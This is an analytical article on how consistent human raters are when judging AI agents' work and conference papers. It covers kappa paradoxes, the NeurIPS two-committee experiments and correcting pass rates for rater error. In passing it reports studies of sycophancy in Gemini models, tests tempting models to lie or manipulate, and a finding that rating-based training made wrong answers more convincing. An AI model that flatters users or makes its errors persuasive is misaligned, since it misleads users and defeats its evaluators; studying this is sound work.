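One common version of the intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool and, unlike an ordinary correlation, counts a consistent difference in severity between them as disagreement. If one rater always scores 10 points below another, their correlation is perfect, but with the same pass mark they would disagree about every deliverable that the more lenient rater passes by less than 10 points.

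### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

The best agent in Mazeika and colleagues' study had a pass rate of 2.5%. Two raters who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more than the 94.4% agreement that the paper describes as high reliability.

Agreement of 94.4% is impossible if raters each accept only 2.5% of deliverables. Two such raters can disagree on at most 5%, which happens when they never accept the same one. Disagreement of 5.6% means that individual raters accepted at least 2.8% on average. This is consistent with the published pass rates, which are calculated after a majority vote and a hand check of the acceptances, but kappa can't be calculated from those rates. The table gives kappa for several acceptance rates, assuming that 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of equally strict raters.

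| Share of deliverables a single rater accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 94.4% agreement | Chance that a second rater shares an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 0.83 | 86% |
| 41.3% | 51.5% | 0.88 | 93% |

The last column is probably the easiest to interpret. If raters accepted 5% of deliverables, a second rater would have agreed with fewer than half of the first rater's acceptances. The 94.4% agreement would then consist mostly of shared rejections, many for obvious faults such as corrupt files. Raters could reliably reject very poor work and still have no common view of what is good enough. In 2025 this disagreement hardly affected the conclusion that agents failed nearly everything, but it did affect any ranking of agents that differed by one or two accepted projects.

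The paper gives no formula for the 94.4%, so it isn't certain what the team compared. The figure most likely covers pairs of individual raters, because the paper describes a "hard disagreement" in its other rating task as one vote for each side. If it is the share of deliverables on which all three raters agreed, pairwise agreement would be 96.3%, since one pair in three still agrees when the vote splits 2–1. Scale Labs writes on its leaderboard that the 94.4% "is achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators", which could suggest a comparison of panels. Agreement between panels is a different quantity from agreement between their members. Conferences have measured panel agreement by having two committees review the same papers.

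Raters reached 94.4% agreement on the 2025 deliverables, using the final version of the instructions. The leaderboard has no newer figure and shows the same 94.4% beside agents from 2026, which pass up to 15.8% of projects. Readers can't assume the same agreement for an agent that passes 41.3% of projects and conclude that the raters' kappa would be 0.88.

If raw agreement falls as agents' work becomes more complex, as Mazeika and colleagues expected, the raters may not be any worse at telling good work from bad. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would rise from 0.41 to 0.59 if raw agreement fell from 94.4% to 80% while the acceptance rate rose from 5% to 41.3%.

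### GDPval's 70.8%

GDPval's agreement of 71%, or 70.8% before rounding, looks much worse than the Remote Labor Index's. It comes from a different formula and a much more even split of verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues give a comparison a score of 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If two experts give scores *H*₁ and *H*₂, their agreement is

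1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of ratings scores 1 if both experts prefer the same deliverable, 0.5 if one prefers the model's deliverable and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer different deliverables. The team averaged these scores over all pairs of ratings for each deliverable, and then over deliverables.

The chance level depends on how often experts call ties. With no ties and an even split between model and human, two experts choosing at random would score 50%. If the three scores were equally common, random experts would match a third of the time, differ by half a point four-ninths of the time and differ by a full point two-ninths of the time, for an average of 55.6%. The same correction as for kappa then gives:

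- no ties: (0.708 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42
- three equally common scores: (0.708 − 0.556) / 0.444 = 0.34

Experts preferred the human's deliverable more often than the model's, which raises the agreement expected by chance, so the true value could be below this range. Experts in the same occupation agree on which of two deliverables is better more often than chance would predict, but not by much.

Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance agreement. They write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because their graders produce ordinal scores. This is fair for the ordinary versions of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, which would treat a tie against a win as a complete disagreement, but it isn't a good reason to omit the correction. Cohen published weighted kappa for ordered scores in 1968, and alpha accepts ordered scores and any number of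 raters. GDPval's formula is already the observed agreement in a linearly weighted kappa, so the team only needed to adjust it for chance.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison, because its raters also compared pairs of deliverables, both made by AI agents, and could call a tie. Two raters gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and preferred opposite deliverables 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, only one of them called a tie. GDPval's formula counts those cases as half agreement, which gives 56.9 + 37.2/2 = 75.5%. If all three answers were equally common, the value corrected for chance would be 0.45. So the gap between 94.4% and 70.8% mostly disappears when raters in both projects do a similar task.

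### The range in 2026

Five papers from 2026 report agreement between people who judged AI agents or models, with results from almost perfect to worse than chance:

- Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that require looking at drawings, charts and maps, had experts check deliverables against detailed rubrics.
- Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had people rate how well language models behaved in conversations designed to tempt them into lying, manipulating or causing harm.
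- Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemini models.
- Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, had experts decide whether "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents, were ready for use in medical research.
- Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, had experts rate 21 AI-written plans for a lung cancer study.

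| Source | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Pass or fail on one rubric criterion | 99.8% raw; Fleiss' kappa 0.996 |
| Petrova and Burden | Behaviour, from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.73 |
| Keough | Sycophantic or not | Average kappa 0.52 to 0.58 |
| Keough | Severity of sycophancy, from 1 to 5 | Average kappa 0.21 |
| Hou and colleagues | Quality, from 0 to 100 | ICC 0.30 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.49) |
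| Hou and colleagues | Four levels of readiness for release | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Yao and colleagues | Quality of method, seven-point items | ICC 0.02 |
| Yao and colleagues | Overall quality, from 1 to 7 | ICC −0.15 |

The two papers with the lowest agreement share several authors and come from the same company, AIPOCH, so they are not entirely separate evidence. The rows also use different statistics, and a kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean the same level of agreement as an ICC of 0.3. But the differences between rows are too large for the choice of statistic to explain. Most of them are due to how narrow the question was, how independent the raters were, and how close the work was to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

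### Narrow questions

The near-perfect agreement in MKA came from questions that left very little room for opinion. Three experts judged one deliverable for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. They gave a separate verdict on each criterion, which stated the expected value, the tolerance or the required field, rather than deciding whether a client would accept the work. All three experts agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. About 70% of verdicts were passes, which puts chance agreement at 57.6%, so the high share of passes doesn't explain the result. Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity because the checks are objective and factual.

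The team also chose the criteria for this study, keeping those with high weights and removing some redundant passes, so the 99.8% may not hold for minor formatting checks.

A rubric like this moves differences of opinion about what makes a good deliverable to an earlier stage, when an expert decides which criteria to include and how much each one counts. In MKA, one professional wrote each task and its rubric, and a second reviewed the task. Two other professionals might have written rather different rubrics for the same job. The 99.8% doesn't measure that variation, or whether the three experts would have agreed on whether to accept the whole deliverable. The Remote Labor Index team found that a deliverable can satisfy a rubric and still be poor.

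Keough's raters agreed less when the question was broader. They agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic (above 0.5) but poorly on how sycophantic it was (0.21). Some of that drop may come from the statistic, since an ordinary kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as just as large a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

The experts in MedSkillAudit answered a broad question on a fine scale. They used the same rubric dimensions but had to combine them into a score out of 100 and one of four verdicts, from "Production Ready" to "Reject". They chose the same verdict for 28 of the 75 skills, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most. All 12 skills whose final verdict was "Reject" had gone to adjudication, including one that Hou and colleagues describe as impossible to install.

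Averaging scores from more raters would raise reliability, but slowly. If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.30, the standard formula for the average of *k* experts, 0.30*k* / (1 + 0.30(*k* − 1)), gives 0.56 for three experts. Getting above 0.8 takes ten experts per deliverable, which few evaluations can afford.

### Independent raters

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the raters judged separately and nobody selected them for agreeing. In the first version of his paper, Keough reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three "primary" raters and took it to confirm that the concept was well defined. He has since withdrawn the figure because he couldn't reproduce it from the data. It seems to have come from an early draft, with only 18 responses and three raters chosen after he had excluded a fourth who agreed with no one.

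The replacement figures also depend on which pairs of raters Keough includes. The average kappa of 0.58 covers nine of the ten pairs. The tenth has a recorded kappa of zero, because one of the two raters gave the same label to all 18 responses they shared, and including it lowers the average to 0.52. The five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person, so he describes their ratings as a consistency check and not as independent ground truth. People who know each other well, and know what Keough hopes to find, could easily agree for reasons unrelated to the responses.

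Training raters creates a milder version of the same problem. The Remote Labor Index trained its raters with instructions that the team had revised until agreement was high enough. The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* discussed their disagreements before scoring the full set. Both are sensible ways to get a consistent standard. The resulting agreement shows that people can learn that standard, but not that other professionals would have arrived at it on their own.

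The MedSkillAudit experts had no such session before they started, and Hou and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because the study had no trained group for comparison. The ICC of 0.30 also mixes two different pairs of raters, because "Expert 1" was two people, one of whom rated the first 45 skills and the other the remaining 30.

Petrova and Burden's result suggests that raters who don't know each other can agree fairly well. The study recruited 50 people with AI experience through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants that also employs the authors. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and alpha was 0.73. The raters had some help, because each conversation came with a list of good and bad behaviours to look for.

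### Work near the line

Raters tend to agree about work that is clearly good or clearly bad. If 99% of raters would reject a deliverable, two raters picked at random will agree about 98% of the time. If raters are evenly split, two will agree only half the time. An evaluation's raw agreement therefore depends heavily on what share of its deliverables are borderline, whoever the raters are.

Petrova and Burden found that their raters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.33 points for behaviour that failed, 0.67 for passes and 1.01 for borderline cases. Borderline scores varied most partly because scores close to 1 or 5 can vary in only one direction. But that limit applies at both ends of the scale, and the raters still differed twice as much over passes as over failures. If the same holds for deliverables, agreement will fall as agents improve, even for work that most people would accept.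 The difference between passes and failures is uncertain, because an automated judge had classed only eight of the sampled conversations as clear failures.

GDPval's results fit this pattern. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, which they explain by saying that weak models' work is easier to tell from a human's and that experts are less likely to prefer it. The second reason would raise agreement even if experts chose without looking at the work. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won 39.0%. Leaving ties aside, experts who chose at random at those rates would agree 78.1% of the time about GPT-4o and 52.4% about GPT-5. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap in agreement of up to 26 points between these two models.

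The choice of items can also make borderline cases unusually common. Keough picked the 73 responses for his human raters because his automated judge's votes varied most on them. His kappas would probably have been higher on a random sample that included enough sycophantic responses.

The 21 plans in Yao and colleagues' study had a related problem, since they were all of similar quality. The two experts differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. That was larger than the effect the study was looking for, as plans written with the help of skills scored an average of 0.39 points higher than those written without. The negative ICC is another case of the kappa paradox, with scores instead of verdicts. The experts might have agreed well if the set had included some terrible plans.

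MedSkillAudit contains an exception. Its 15 skills for designing research protocols had final scores between 80 and 91, on both sides of the 85-point threshold for "Production Ready", yet only one of them needed adjudication, compared with all 15 skills for academic writing. The experts may have agreed more clearly on what makes a good protocol than on what makes good writing.

How many cases are close calls also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which an expert had preferred the human's deliverable to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts judged the model's work better than the human's. In about 29% they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining 48% or so, acceptable but weaker than the human's. Two experts can easily disagree about which of two usable reports is better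 while agreeing that a client could accept either. GDPval's 70.8% measures agreement on the ranking, and the same experts might agree considerably more often on whether to accept the work.

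## What happened when conferences reviewed the same papers twice

The direct way to measure agreement between whole panels is to have a second panel review the same work without knowing about the first. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference, has run this test twice, in 2014 (then called NIPS) and in 2021.

At NeurIPS, a committee judges whether to accept each submitted paper. Several reviewers score it and write reports, the authors can reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, then recommends accepting or rejecting it.

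### Two experiments with nearly the same result

In 2014 the NIPS chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two committees, each of which reviewed all 170. Four of these papers later dropped out. The reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did, so Lawrence couldn't rule out that the duplicates got slightly preferential treatment (*Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*).

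Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment as that year's chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, without telling either committee. Submitting authors received both sets of reviews and were told to answer them independently. The results cover the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

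| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.6% | 14.9% |
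| Cohen's kappa (calculated) | 0.330 | 0.345 |

The percentages look very different from one another, but they all describe the same disputed papers. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances and 1,363 rejections between them. Each of the 203 disputed papers accounts for one acceptance and one rejection, so the other committee contradicted 203 of the 401 acceptances (50.6%) and 203 of the 1,363 rejections (14.9%). In general, if *a* is the average acceptance rate and *d* is the share of papers in dispute:

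- share of acceptances contradicted = *d* / 2*a*
- share of rejections contradicted = *d* / 2(1 − *a*)
- kappa ≈ 1 − *d* / 2*a*(1 − *a*)

A conference could accurately report that its two committees agreed on 77% of papers, or that the second committee would have rejected half of the papers the first accepted. Readers need the figure for accepted papers to judge how reliable an acceptance is.

These formulas also explain why published accounts of the 2014 experiment differ. In Communications of the ACM, the machine learning researcher John Langford put the share of acceptances contradicted at about 60%. The first formula gives that figure for 26% disagreement and a 22% acceptance rate, roughly the rate for the whole conference. The duplicated papers had a 26% acceptance rate, which gives 49.4%. Beygelzimer and colleagues rounded the acceptance rate to 25% and so reported a 31% improvement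 over random decisions, which would make kappa 0.31.

The 2021 results depend a little on how one counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count them as accepted by neither committee. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out, which raises disagreement to 26.6% of the remaining 764 papers and lowers kappa to 0.31. The share of acceptances that the other committee contradicted is 50.6% either way, because neither committee had accepted a withdrawn paper.

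Any difference between the two years is smaller than the sampling error. Lawrence estimated that a rerun of the 2014 conference would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. Huang's interval for 2021 is 43% to 55%. Submissions increased more than fivefold between the experiments, but there is no evidence in the data that decisions became less consistent.

### What the committees disagreed about

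After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written and asked for their view. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Chairs stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of responses and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. The chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones, and people are slow to change their opinions.

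When they made their decisions, the area chairs also recorded which ones could easily have gone one step up or down. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if an acceptance that could be "bumped down" counts as consistent with a rejection, and a rejection that could be bumped up counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance. Close calls therefore account for about 30% of the disagreement.

Some of the remaining disagreements were about how much a contribution mattered. Others were oversights, where one committee missed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other found. A second committee is useful for catching such errors. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had recommended them, and accepted two more conditionally because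 the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

For 24 papers, about one in eight of the disputed ones, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Unanimity within a panel is therefore weak evidence about what other raters would decide, particularly if the panel has discussed the work.

More time and expertise might not remove the disagreement. In *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When co-authors had written the same two papers, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though few people could know those papers more thoroughly. But some pairs were presumably close in quality, and ranking two good papers is harder than spotting a bad one.

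A flaw in the 2021 design may have added to the disagreement. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, and for 50 papers they replied only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy. The effect on acceptances can't have been large, since only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

### A higher bar makes acceptances less repeatable

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for spotlights or oral presentations. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these categories, and the area chairs' notes on borderline cases, to work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

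| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Acceptances contradicted | Improvement over random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except posters that could be bumped down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also rejections that could be bumped up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

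The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers as orals or spotlights, with only three in common. (The 5.4% comes from these counts; the paper's text gives 5.8%.) When Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues first announced the results in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, they pointed out that each committee had rejected more than half of the other's spotlights.

At this strictest bar, the committees still agreed on 94.6% of papers. Raw agreement as high as the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% is therefore possible even when evaluators disagree almost completely about which work to pick.

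Lawrence explains why selectivity has this effect. Papers vary continuously in quality, and the acceptance threshold often falls where many papers are close in quality. When only a few papers belong above the threshold, many more are just below it, and any of those can get in if its reviewers are generous. Even with a small amount of noise, papers accepted this way can make up a large share of a short list.

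Selectivity explains only part of the 88.8%. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated the conference with a model fitted to both experiments. When the simulated committees chose orals and spotlights by average reviewer score alone, 24% were chosen again in a rerun, close to the roughly 25% that the real 2021 scores would have given. The real choices overlapped by only 11%. The chairs also considered things like whether a paper would interest a broad audience, and this extra judgment seems to have made the selection less repeatable. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the real overlap was only three papers.

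A smaller experiment also found more agreement about bad papers than about good ones. Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, had two 12-person committees review all 51 submissions to the applied track of the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms. According to *PART 1*, Bast's article in Communications of the ACM, the committees' lists of accepted papers overlapped by 58%. One committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17, and neither considered accepting any paper that the other had clearly rejected. Of the nine papers that were clear acceptances in one committee, the other rejected four, and only two were clear acceptances in both.

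### How much of a score reviewers share

Before the 2014 results came in, Lawrence had described a statistical model of review scores in a blog post, *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014):

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

The model splits the score *y*ᵢⱼ that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* into three parts. The first, *f*ᵢ, is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it. The offset *b*ⱼ is how generous or severe the reviewer is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Because reviewers score several papers and papers have several reviewers, the model can separate the effect of a harsh reviewer from that of a weak paper. It treats the three parts as independent and normally distributed, and estimates the variance of each.

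Lawrence's slides, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021), give the fitted variances as 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for reviewer offset (differences in severity) and 1.27 for personal opinion. Reviewer offset accounts for only 9% of the total variance, so correcting for it helps a little. After that correction, personal opinion makes up 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 49.8%, of the remaining variance.

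The slides label the two halves "objective" and "subjective", which is a stronger claim than the model supports. Shared quality includes any prejudice shared by all reviewers. Personal opinion includes slips of attention as well as taste, because the model can't separate them when no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

If half of a corrected score is shared, two reviews of the same paper should have a correlation of 0.50. Averages of several reviews should agree better, because personal opinions partly cancel out. With three reviews on each side, the model predicts a correlation of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. The average scores of the two 2014 committees had a correlation of 0.55, which is clearly lower, since the 95% interval for 166 papers runs from about 0.43 to 0.65. The slides present this result as confirmation of the model, but it is close only to the prediction for single reviews.

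A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviews implies a correlation of only 0.29 between single reviews, which the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues also assumes. The 2021 committees' final scores correlated at 0.586, from which Huang derives a single-review correlation of 0.32 if each committee had three reviewers and 0.26 if it had four. Reviewers on different committees therefore seem to share less than a third of the variation in their scores.

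Discussion is one likely reason the model overestimated the shared part. Reviewers' scores move closer together after they read each other's reports, and a model fitted to those scores will count this as shared recognition of quality. Huang describes the same problem with a model of scores at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. With four reviewers per committee, that model predicted 21.9% disagreement at NeurIPS 2021, but the actual figure was 26.6% among papers that weren't withdrawn. Adding randomness in the area chairs' decisions to the simulation raised disagreement to 25.7%, so this randomness could also explain the gap.

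At NeurIPS 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. It brought Bast's committees closer together. Among papers that were at least considered for acceptance, the correlation between their rankings rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after each paper's reviewers had talked, then fell to 0.58 after the wider debate about borderline papers. Discussion may have helped more there because Bast's community was small and close-knit, and the organisers chased members who didn't reply.

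By a rough calculation, committees of three make more consistent decisions than single reviewers. Suppose two reviewers' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.29, and each reviewer accepts the top quarter of papers. Each would then reject about 62% of the papers the other accepted. For two committees of three, the figure would be about half, and for random selection it would be 75%.

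### Repeat reviews since 2021

No conference appears to have published another two-committee experiment in 2025 or 2026. ICLR came close by accident when a leak during its 2026 review exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and some reviewers were pressured to change their scores. According to ICLR (2026), the organisers restored the scores from before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. They found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But each paper received only one final decision, so the episode doesn't show how many decisions a second committee would have changed.

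Researchers have instead tried to estimate repeatability from public scores. Huang simulated second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated reruns using the scores reviewers gave before discussion. A rerun returned 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 but 47% in 2027, when random selection would have returned 32%. The two studies are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores.

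The fall through 2025 came from papers' scores moving closer together. Fewer papers got clearly high scores and more clustered around the acceptance bar, so the differences between papers shrank much faster than reviewers' disagreement about a given paper, which shrank only slightly. Kappa falls for the same reason when deliverables are all of similar quality.

The larger drop, between 2026 and 2027, came mostly from changes to the review procedure. ICLR went from six rating levels to four, and papers had about three reviews instead of four. In the simulation, 21% of papers then had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff. The Remote Labor Index also combines three votes on a short scale, so many of its close cases could look identical in the data.

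### Consistent committees can still be wrong

None of these experiments measures whether the committees picked the right papers. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistency doesn't imply correctness, and they advise against trying to remove subjectivity from reviewing. They also compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts about seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 ± 0.049, hardly distinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers, many of which later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations.

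Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, so the result doesn't establish that reviewers could recognise bad papers but not good ones. Suppose scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference simply accepted the top quarter by score. With normally distributed data, the correlation would be about 0.15 among the accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected ones. The ± 0.049 matches one standard error for the 414 accepted papers, so a true value of 0.15 would be just about compatible with the data, though a strong relationship is unlikely.

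Citations are also a poor measure of quality. A paper can collect them because its topic became fashionable, its authors are famous or others want to correct it. A sound result in a small field may get very few. Authors often revise rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, so the citations go to a version that the 2014 reviewers never saw.

Simulations show that review decisions can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. Arbuzov and colleagues added to their model of NeurIPS a shared preference for polished presentation that was unrelated to a paper's quality. The share of accepted papers that were accepted again in a rerun rose from about 50% to 56%, but the acceptance rate for papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality fell from 75% to 66%. The researchers assumed the strength of this preference, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't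 measure it in real reviewers.

Discussion can have a similar effect. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR reviewers who changed their scores as reviewers typically do after discussion, but who learned nothing new about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Low scores were far more likely to rise than high ones were to fall, so papers with one dissatisfied reviewer moved up whether or not that reviewer was right. Real discussions also correct misunderstandings, which the simulation leaves out.

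*APRES* (2026) found that committees of language model reviewers agreed with each other more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. Models trained on similar data may well share blind spots, so their agreement alone is no reason to prefer their verdicts.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Raters of agents should be more consistent than conference reviewers, for two reasons. NeurIPS reviewers judge originality and significance, which are partly matters of taste, whereas a freelance brief states what the client wants. Raters on the Remote Labor Index can also compare the agent's work with a professional's version. Where a task has definite answers, agreement can be nearly perfect, as it was for the individual rubric criteria in MKA. But definite answers help only if someone checks them, and some NeurIPS committees accepted papers with incorrect proofs.

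The quality of the work also varies more in some agent evaluations than at a conference. Raters could reject the corrupt and incomplete deliverables of 2025 as confidently as Bast's committees rejected the weakest third of submissions. As agents improve, fewer deliverables will be that easy to reject. Higher pass rates should make a second set of raters more likely to repeat each acceptance, as in the NeurIPS figures, but many borderline deliverables would make them less likely to do so.

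Other differences suggest that agent evaluations could be less repeatable. Some rely on one rater per item, whereas a conference verdict combines several reviews and an area chair's decision. However, agreement between individual GDPval experts was about 34–42% of the way from chance to perfect, close to the 33–35% for whole NeurIPS committees, which suggests that ranking two deliverables is easier than selecting papers.

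Conferences also have a quota. Both NeurIPS committees knew roughly what share of papers to accept, so neither could be much stricter than the other overall. In 2021 they accepted 23.4% and 22.1% of papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Agent evaluations have no quota, so a severe panel can fail almost everything. A second panel might therefore change the agent's pass rate as well as the list of tasks it passed. Even if the pass rate stays the same, the second panel may disagree with the first about which tasks the agent can do.

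Evaluators could copy the NeurIPS design by having a second panel rate the same work without seeing the first panel's verdicts. This would show directly how many of an agent's acceptances other raters would repeat. The closest existing test is in software, where maintainers have re-reviewed code changes that their projects had already merged. Duplicating a tenth of the Remote Labor Index would cover only 24 projects, too few to learn much from. But having a second panel rate all 240 would only double the rating time, which was about 137 hours per agent in 2025.

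## How rater errors change a pass rate

Rater errors cancel out only when raters wrongly accept as many deliverables as they wrongly reject, which rarely happens. When an agent does most tasks badly, raters have many chances to accept bad work and few to reject good work, so the agent's measured pass rate tends to be too high. Adding tasks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this bias.

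Correcting for these errors means adopting the fact reading, under which each deliverable either meets the standard or doesn't, whatever the raters decide.

### The formula and its inverse

Suppose an agent does 20 of 100 tasks well and 80 badly. If raters accept 90% of the good work and 10% of the bad, they accept 18 good deliverables and 8 bad ones, so the agent scores 26% instead of 20%. In general, let π be the true pass rate, *s* the chance that raters accept good work, and *f* the chance that they accept bad work. Then

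observed rate = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve this for the true rate:

π = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives back the 20%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way, with *s* as the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* as its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade other models, and the arithmetic is the same when the grader is a person.

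With the error rates in the example, the score is right only for an agent that truly passes half its tasks. An agent that passes 5% scores 14%, and one that passes 95% scores 86%.

Rater errors also shrink the measured gap between agents. If raters make errors at the same rates on two agents' work, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8 points here. The better agent still scores higher as long as *s* is larger than *f*.

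But the error rates may differ between agents. Suppose two agents each do 30% of their tasks well, and raters accept 90% of the good work from either. The raters accept 10% of the first agent's bad work but 30% of the second's, because its mistakes are harder to see. The first agent scores 34% and the second 48%, although they are equally good. Such a difference is realistic, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings made a model's wrong answers more convincing. In cases like this, Edwards and colleagues estimate *s* and *f* separately for each group, so an evaluator would estimate them separately for each agent.

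### Where the correction breaks down

Evaluators rarely know *s* and *f* exactly. They can estimate them by giving raters some work whose quality they have established in another way, but this adds uncertainty of its own. If the evaluation has *n* tasks, and the check used *m* good deliverables and *r* bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[observed(1 − observed)/*n* + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*r*] / (*s* − *f*)²

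Edwards and colleagues apply this correction to HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, because the earlier study had tested only 32 people without HIV. The same would happen with a weak agent, because the variance of the specificity is multiplied by (1 − π)², which is close to 1 when π is small. An evaluator of a weak agent should therefore test raters mainly on work known to be bad.

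The formula also divides by *s* − *f*, so the estimate becomes unstable when raters can barely tell good work from bad, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If raters accept good and bad work equally often, their verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

The correction sometimes gives an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were in the catalogue. For one catalogue, the automated judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero and the judge does better than chance, the corrected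 rate can't be above zero.

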